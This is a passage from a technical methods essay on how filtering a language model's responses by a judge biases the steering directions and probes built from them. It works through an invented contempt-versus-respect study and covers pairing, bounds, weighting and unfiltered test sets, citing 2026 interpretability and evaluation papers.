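Trimming this share from the top of the outcomes gives the lower bound, and trimming it from the bottom gives the upper bound.

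In the invented study, 60% of contempt responses and 100% of respect responses pass. All 60 contempt responses come from scenarios that also pass under respect, so they all belong in the comparison, and the share to trim from the contempt set is $0/0.60 = 0$. The share to trim from the respect set is $0.40/1.00 = 40\%$, because 40 of its responses come from scenarios where contempt failed. If nobody knew which 40 these were, they could be the highest or the lowest.

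The outcome has to be a single number, such as the projection onto a direction that the team fixed using other data. Suppose the kept contempt responses average 30, and the respect responses average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. If the respect values follow a normal distribution, removing the highest 40% lowers their average to 6.8, and removing the lowest 40% raises it to 13.2. The difference between the poles is then between 16.8 and 23.2, compared with a simple estimate of 20.

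The bounds widen quickly as more items fail. With pass rates of 60% at both poles and the same spread, the team would have to trim two thirds of each set, and the difference could be from about 9 to 31. With pass rates of 50%, there are no finite bounds. In the nuclear weapons survey, the bounds for all the conditions overlapped, so the effects of the different versions could not be fully separated.

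### What is different about a language model

These bounds are wide because researchers can't observe how the same person would have done on the check under another treatment. Someone who has read that a conventional strike would be 90% effective can't then read the 45% version without being influenced by the first. But a language model can answer each scenario under both instructions, with no memory of the other run. The team therefore knows which 40 respect responses belong to scenarios where contempt failed, and can remove them.

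In the example where respect always passes, dropping whole pairs leaves 60 pairs, and both sets are 75% fictional, so the fiction term is zero. The same holds for every other scenario feature that affects both poles equally, including unmeasured ones. Pairing balances these features exactly, whereas random assignment balances them only on average.

Pairing can leave few examples, however. In the example with equal pass rates, only 20 to 30 of the 100 pairs can pass at both poles, and about 27 will if passing at one pole is unrelated to passing at the other within each type. A direction built from so few pairs is noisy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared directions built from small samples with a reference built from 500 pairs. On most of its 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9 with the reference. Given ordinary sampling error,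 a dataset that just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs would reach only about 0.7 with 27.

The surviving pairs also represent a narrower population. Suppose contempt changes the activations by $d_F$ in fictional scenarios and by $d_E$ in everyday ones. The 60 pairs give the direction $0.75\,d_F + 0.25\,d_E$, although the team chose its scenarios to weight the two equally. If the model represents contempt in fiction, such as a wizard's scorn for an apprentice, differently from an assistant's scorn for a user, the direction mostly represents the fictional kind.

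Chance affects which pairs survive, because the model samples its responses. A scenario where contempt passes 60% of the time may be kept on one run and dropped on the next. More importantly, pairing doesn't reduce the last term in the formula, $\bar e_C - \bar e_R$, which covers features of the individual response. Suppose that in every scenario, half of the model's contemptuous replies are insults and half are cool dismissals, and that the judge passes 90% of the insults but 30% of the dismissals. The kept contempt set will be 75% insults. Dropping pairs can't correct this, since both kinds of reply come from the same scenarios.

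A study can avoid selecting on the response by not using responses at all. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) looked for what makes chatbots bring up irrelevant details of their persona. It recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, once with the full list of details and once with only those that fit the current topic, and averaged the differences. Because this method uses no responses, they can't bias the result, but a judge also has none to check. For contempt, the activations at that token might reflect little more than the wording of the instruction.

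### Keeping only correct answers

Some research on whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out first uses a closely related filter. Researchers change one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match, and some analyses include only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, October 2026) measures how much this filter changes the result.

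They used arithmetic problems in which a program can calculate the new correct answer after any change. Let $C$ be 1 if the model solved the original problem, and let $A$ be 1 if it gave the new correct answer after the change. The difference between the success rate on correctly solved problems and the rate on all problems is exactly

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

Keeping only the problems a model solves changes its measured rate of proper responses by the covariance between solving the original and responding properly to the change, divided by the share of originals solved. This is an algebraic identity. GLM-5.3 was tested on 1,000 problems. It solved 515 of the originals, responded properly to 507 of the changes, and did both in 299 cases. The covariance is $0.299 - 0.507 \times 0.515 \approx 0.038$, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074. Keeping only correct answers therefore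 raised the measured rate by 7.4 percentage points, from 50.7% to 58.1%. The gap was also positive in three other models, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the confidence intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero.

This is partly because correct answers come disproportionately from easier problems. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems with one changeable operation and 30% of those with eleven, and it usually responded better to changes in the shorter problems. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

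The same identity gives the bias in the invented study. Let $A$ be 1 for a fictional scenario and $C$ be 1 if contempt passes. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(A, C) = 0.45 - 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.15$, and $0.15/0.60 = 0.25$, the 25-point shift from before. The identity also applies to each number in the activations, so the team can calculate exactly how far the filter moved each pole. But that movement combines the intended change, such as the removal of refusals, with the unintended change in the mix of scenarios. Calculating the movement within each scenario type helps distinguish the two.

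Pan and Pan recommend using all responses whenever researchers can measure the outcome for every one. This is good advice for testing a contempt direction but less suitable for building one, because a refusal is not an example of contempt, however well the team measures its activations.

### Testing different cutoffs

If a filter biases the direction, changing the cutoff may change the result. Geng and colleagues tried this on 112 traits that remained usable under all of their selection rules. They measured how closely the relations among the model's trait directions matched those in people's ratings of fictional characters:

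| Responses used | Agreement with human ratings | Correlation with the model's 30/70 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs of 30 and 70 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Cutoffs of 20 and 80 | 0.865 | 0.998 |
| Cutoffs of 10 and 90 | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| 30 most extreme per pole | 0.854 | 0.980 |
| 10 most extreme per pole | 0.832 | 0.958 |

Once responses have passed the cutoffs of 30 and 70, a stricter cutoff makes little difference. Smaller samples may explain the slightly lower figures for the strictest rules. But the researchers saved activations only for responses that passed the original filter, so any bias from that filter would affect every row of the table.

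The choice of traits also affects the agreement, which was 0.864 for these 112 traits but 0.765 for all 385 in the main study. The comparison between rows is fair because each row uses the same traits. But the 112 include only traits that produced extreme responses at both poles, and less clear-cut traits might be more sensitive to the cutoff.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering with and without a filter, and its results are good evidence that filtering can help. It built a steering direction from selected points in a model's written reasoning, keeping only those that scored above a threshold for stability. With no filter, the steered model solved 42.6% of a set of math problems. Accuracy rose steadily with the threshold to 49.6% at 0.8, where 36 points remained, then fell at 0.9 because too few points were left.

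To check whether using fewer examples had helped by itself, the researchers built five directions from random sets of the same size. These averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from which examples they kept. The test is more convincing because solving math problems is a separate outcome from the stability score. The best of several thresholds will usually look a little better than it is, but that probably can't explain a gain of seven points. Still, better steering doesn't show that a direction contains only the intended property, since a contempt direction that partly represents fiction might also steer well.

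### When the filter also chooses the test

A direction can look better than it is if the same judge selects the examples for building it and for testing it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judge that favors insults passes every insult and no cool dismissals. A probe built from the passing responses may learn to detect only insults. Every contemptuous response in a test set filtered by the same judge is also an insult, so the probe would get a perfect score. If 40% of the contempt that people recognize is cool dismissal, the probe could miss all of it without lowering that score.

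Judge models do use surface cues that a probe might learn. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with probes of the judges' activations. The probes were more accurate than the verdicts when the candidate answers differed in surface features such as length, but this advantage shrank to about zero on sets that balanced length. This suggests that length had biased the verdicts away from what the judges otherwise represented about the answers.

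Restricting a test to clear cases is sometimes reasonable. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) aimed to measure how well probes detect a concept, apart from how well the model does the task. Its test set therefore included a spam message only if the model leaned toward calling it spam, and an ordinary message only if the model leaned the other way. This fits that aim, but the results provide little evidence of how a probe would do on messages that confuse the model. The paper also suggests using a stricter threshold to remove uncertain examples, or using a probe to do the filtering. A similar probe tested on the filtered set would then be scored on examples that a probe like it had helped select.

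Human validation can have the same weakness. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gave human raters pairs of texts, one that the judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70. The raters agreed with the judge on 86 to 97% of the pairs, depending on the trait and the rater. This is good evidence that the judge recognizes obvious differences, but it doesn't test the judge on responses near the cutoff, where filtering decisions are hardest.

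Researchers can filter finished directions as well as responses. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) steered a model with candidate directions and kept only those whose effect matched their description well enough. This is a sensible way to discard meaningless directions, but the average match for the remaining ones would be high because the filter removed the poor matches. Researchers would need new instructions to measure how well the remaining directions work.

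### Measuring and reducing the bias

The most useful safeguard is an unfiltered test set. The team would write new scenarios, run them under the contempt, respect and neutral conditions, and have people label every response without knowing which instruction the model was given. It would report the probe's results separately for clear contempt, ambiguous replies, refusals and ordinary politeness.

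The labels have to describe the response, not the prompt. Suppose 60% of the responses to the contempt instruction are contemptuous and the rest look just like respectful ones. Even a perfect contempt detector, if tested on identifying the instruction, would have an AUROC of only $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) similarly argues that when some texts in a set don't carry the social bias being probed for, no classifier, however complex, can overcome the dilution. It advises counting the texts that do carry the bias before interpreting a poor score.

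The team should also build the direction with and without the filter and report the cosine between the two. The smaller sample alone could lower the cosine, so the team needs a baseline, which it can get by drawing many random sets of 60 pairs from the full 100 and comparing the direction built from each set with the full direction. If the random sets give cosines of 0.93 to 0.96 and the filtered pairs give 0.70, the filter has changed the direction by more than chance would. To find out how the direction changed, the team can build a fiction direction from the neutral replies to the two types of scenario and check how much of the change lies along it.

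*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares image models with people's judgments of how natural pictures look. It reports results with and without screening out inconsistent raters, so readers can see that the screening mattered little. In the condition where screening removed the most people, the median correlation over 25 models was 0.277 with screening and 0.255 without.

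Filtering can also distort comparisons between directions for different attitudes. If the filter keeps fictional scenarios more often than others for both contempt and anger, both directions will contain some of the fiction effect and look more alike than they should. For example, if the two attitudes are perpendicular, each has a 25-point gap, and the fiction effect is twice as long as either attitude's, the measured cosine would be 0.20 instead of zero.

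*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a similar effect in a speech model. It built emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers, then rebuilt them so that the two directions being compared never shared a speaker. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions had come from shared voices. Using different scenarios for contempt and anger would likewise remove similarity due to particular scenarios, but the team would also have to balance fictional and everyday scenarios.

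For experiments on people, Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring attention before the treatment, so that the treatment can't affect who stays in the sample. A team studying a model can get much the same protection by using separate responses to select scenarios. It could draw ten responses per scenario at each pole, use five to decide which scenarios to keep, and build the direction from all of the other five, including any that fail. Individual quirks in the responses used to build the direction then can't affect which scenarios are kept.

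Suppose the team keeps only scenarios where contempt passes in at least four of the first five attempts. With pass rates of 90% and 30%, about 46 fictional scenarios and one or two everyday ones would qualify. About 88% of the new responses would pass, compared with 60% before selection. The fiction term would still be zero, since both poles use the same scenarios, but the direction would almost exclusively represent contempt in fiction. To draw conclusions about contempt toward ordinary users, the team would need an instruction that works in everyday scenarios.

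Weighting keeps more of the original population. The team can divide the weight of each contempt response it keeps by the pass rate for that response's scenario type, so that the 45 fictional responses count as 50 and the 15 everyday ones also count as 50. The fictional share is then 50% at both poles. Weighting also adds noise, since the 60 weighted responses give only about as much precision as 45 equally weighted ones. The 15 everyday responses must also represent the 35 that failed, and they may be unusual.

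Weighting corrects only for features that the team has measured. Pan and Pan weighted their correct answers by the number of operations, which removed only 23 to 34% of the selection gap. If the same scenarios ran at both poles, dropping pairs is safer. Otherwise, weighting is more useful, and the bounds of Aronow and colleagues are another option, but they are informative only when few items fail.

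### When keeping the failures is worse

Researchers who study people also disagree about removing failures. According to *To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020), some accounting researchers recommend removing them because it increases statistical power, while others warn that it endangers randomization. Aronow and colleagues advise focusing on the comparison that includes everyone, which correctly estimates the effect of *assigning* a treatment. In the invented study, that effect is the contempt instruction's effect on the activations. But the team wants a direction for contempt, and 40 of its 100 examples show no contempt.

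Refusals are the clearest case for filtering. *ALTSTEER* (2026) built a refusal direction from harmful prompts by subtracting the average activations for prompts the model answered from the average for those it refused. A team that leaves 15 refusals in its contempt set and none in its respect set is accidentally doing something similar.

In the invented study, keeping every response gives the contempt term a weight of 0.60 and the refusal term 0.15, a ratio of four to one. Dropping only the failed contempt responses gives the contempt term a weight of 1 and the fiction term 0.25, which is the same ratio. Leaving aside the ordinary polite answers, filtering therefore gives a better direction if refusals differ from respectful responses by more than fictional responses differ from everyday ones. If refusals are five times as far from the respectful responses as the contemptuous ones are, as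 in the earlier example, filtering is worse only if the fiction effect is more than five times as long as the contempt effect. Dropping the whole pair when its contempt response fails avoids both the refusal error and the fiction error.

The team could instead keep the refusals and subtract a known refusal direction afterward, but this would probably leave some refusal behind. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) built directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they were distinct but shared a common core. Declining to belittle a user differs from declining to help with something dangerous, so a direction built from one may not fully remove the other.
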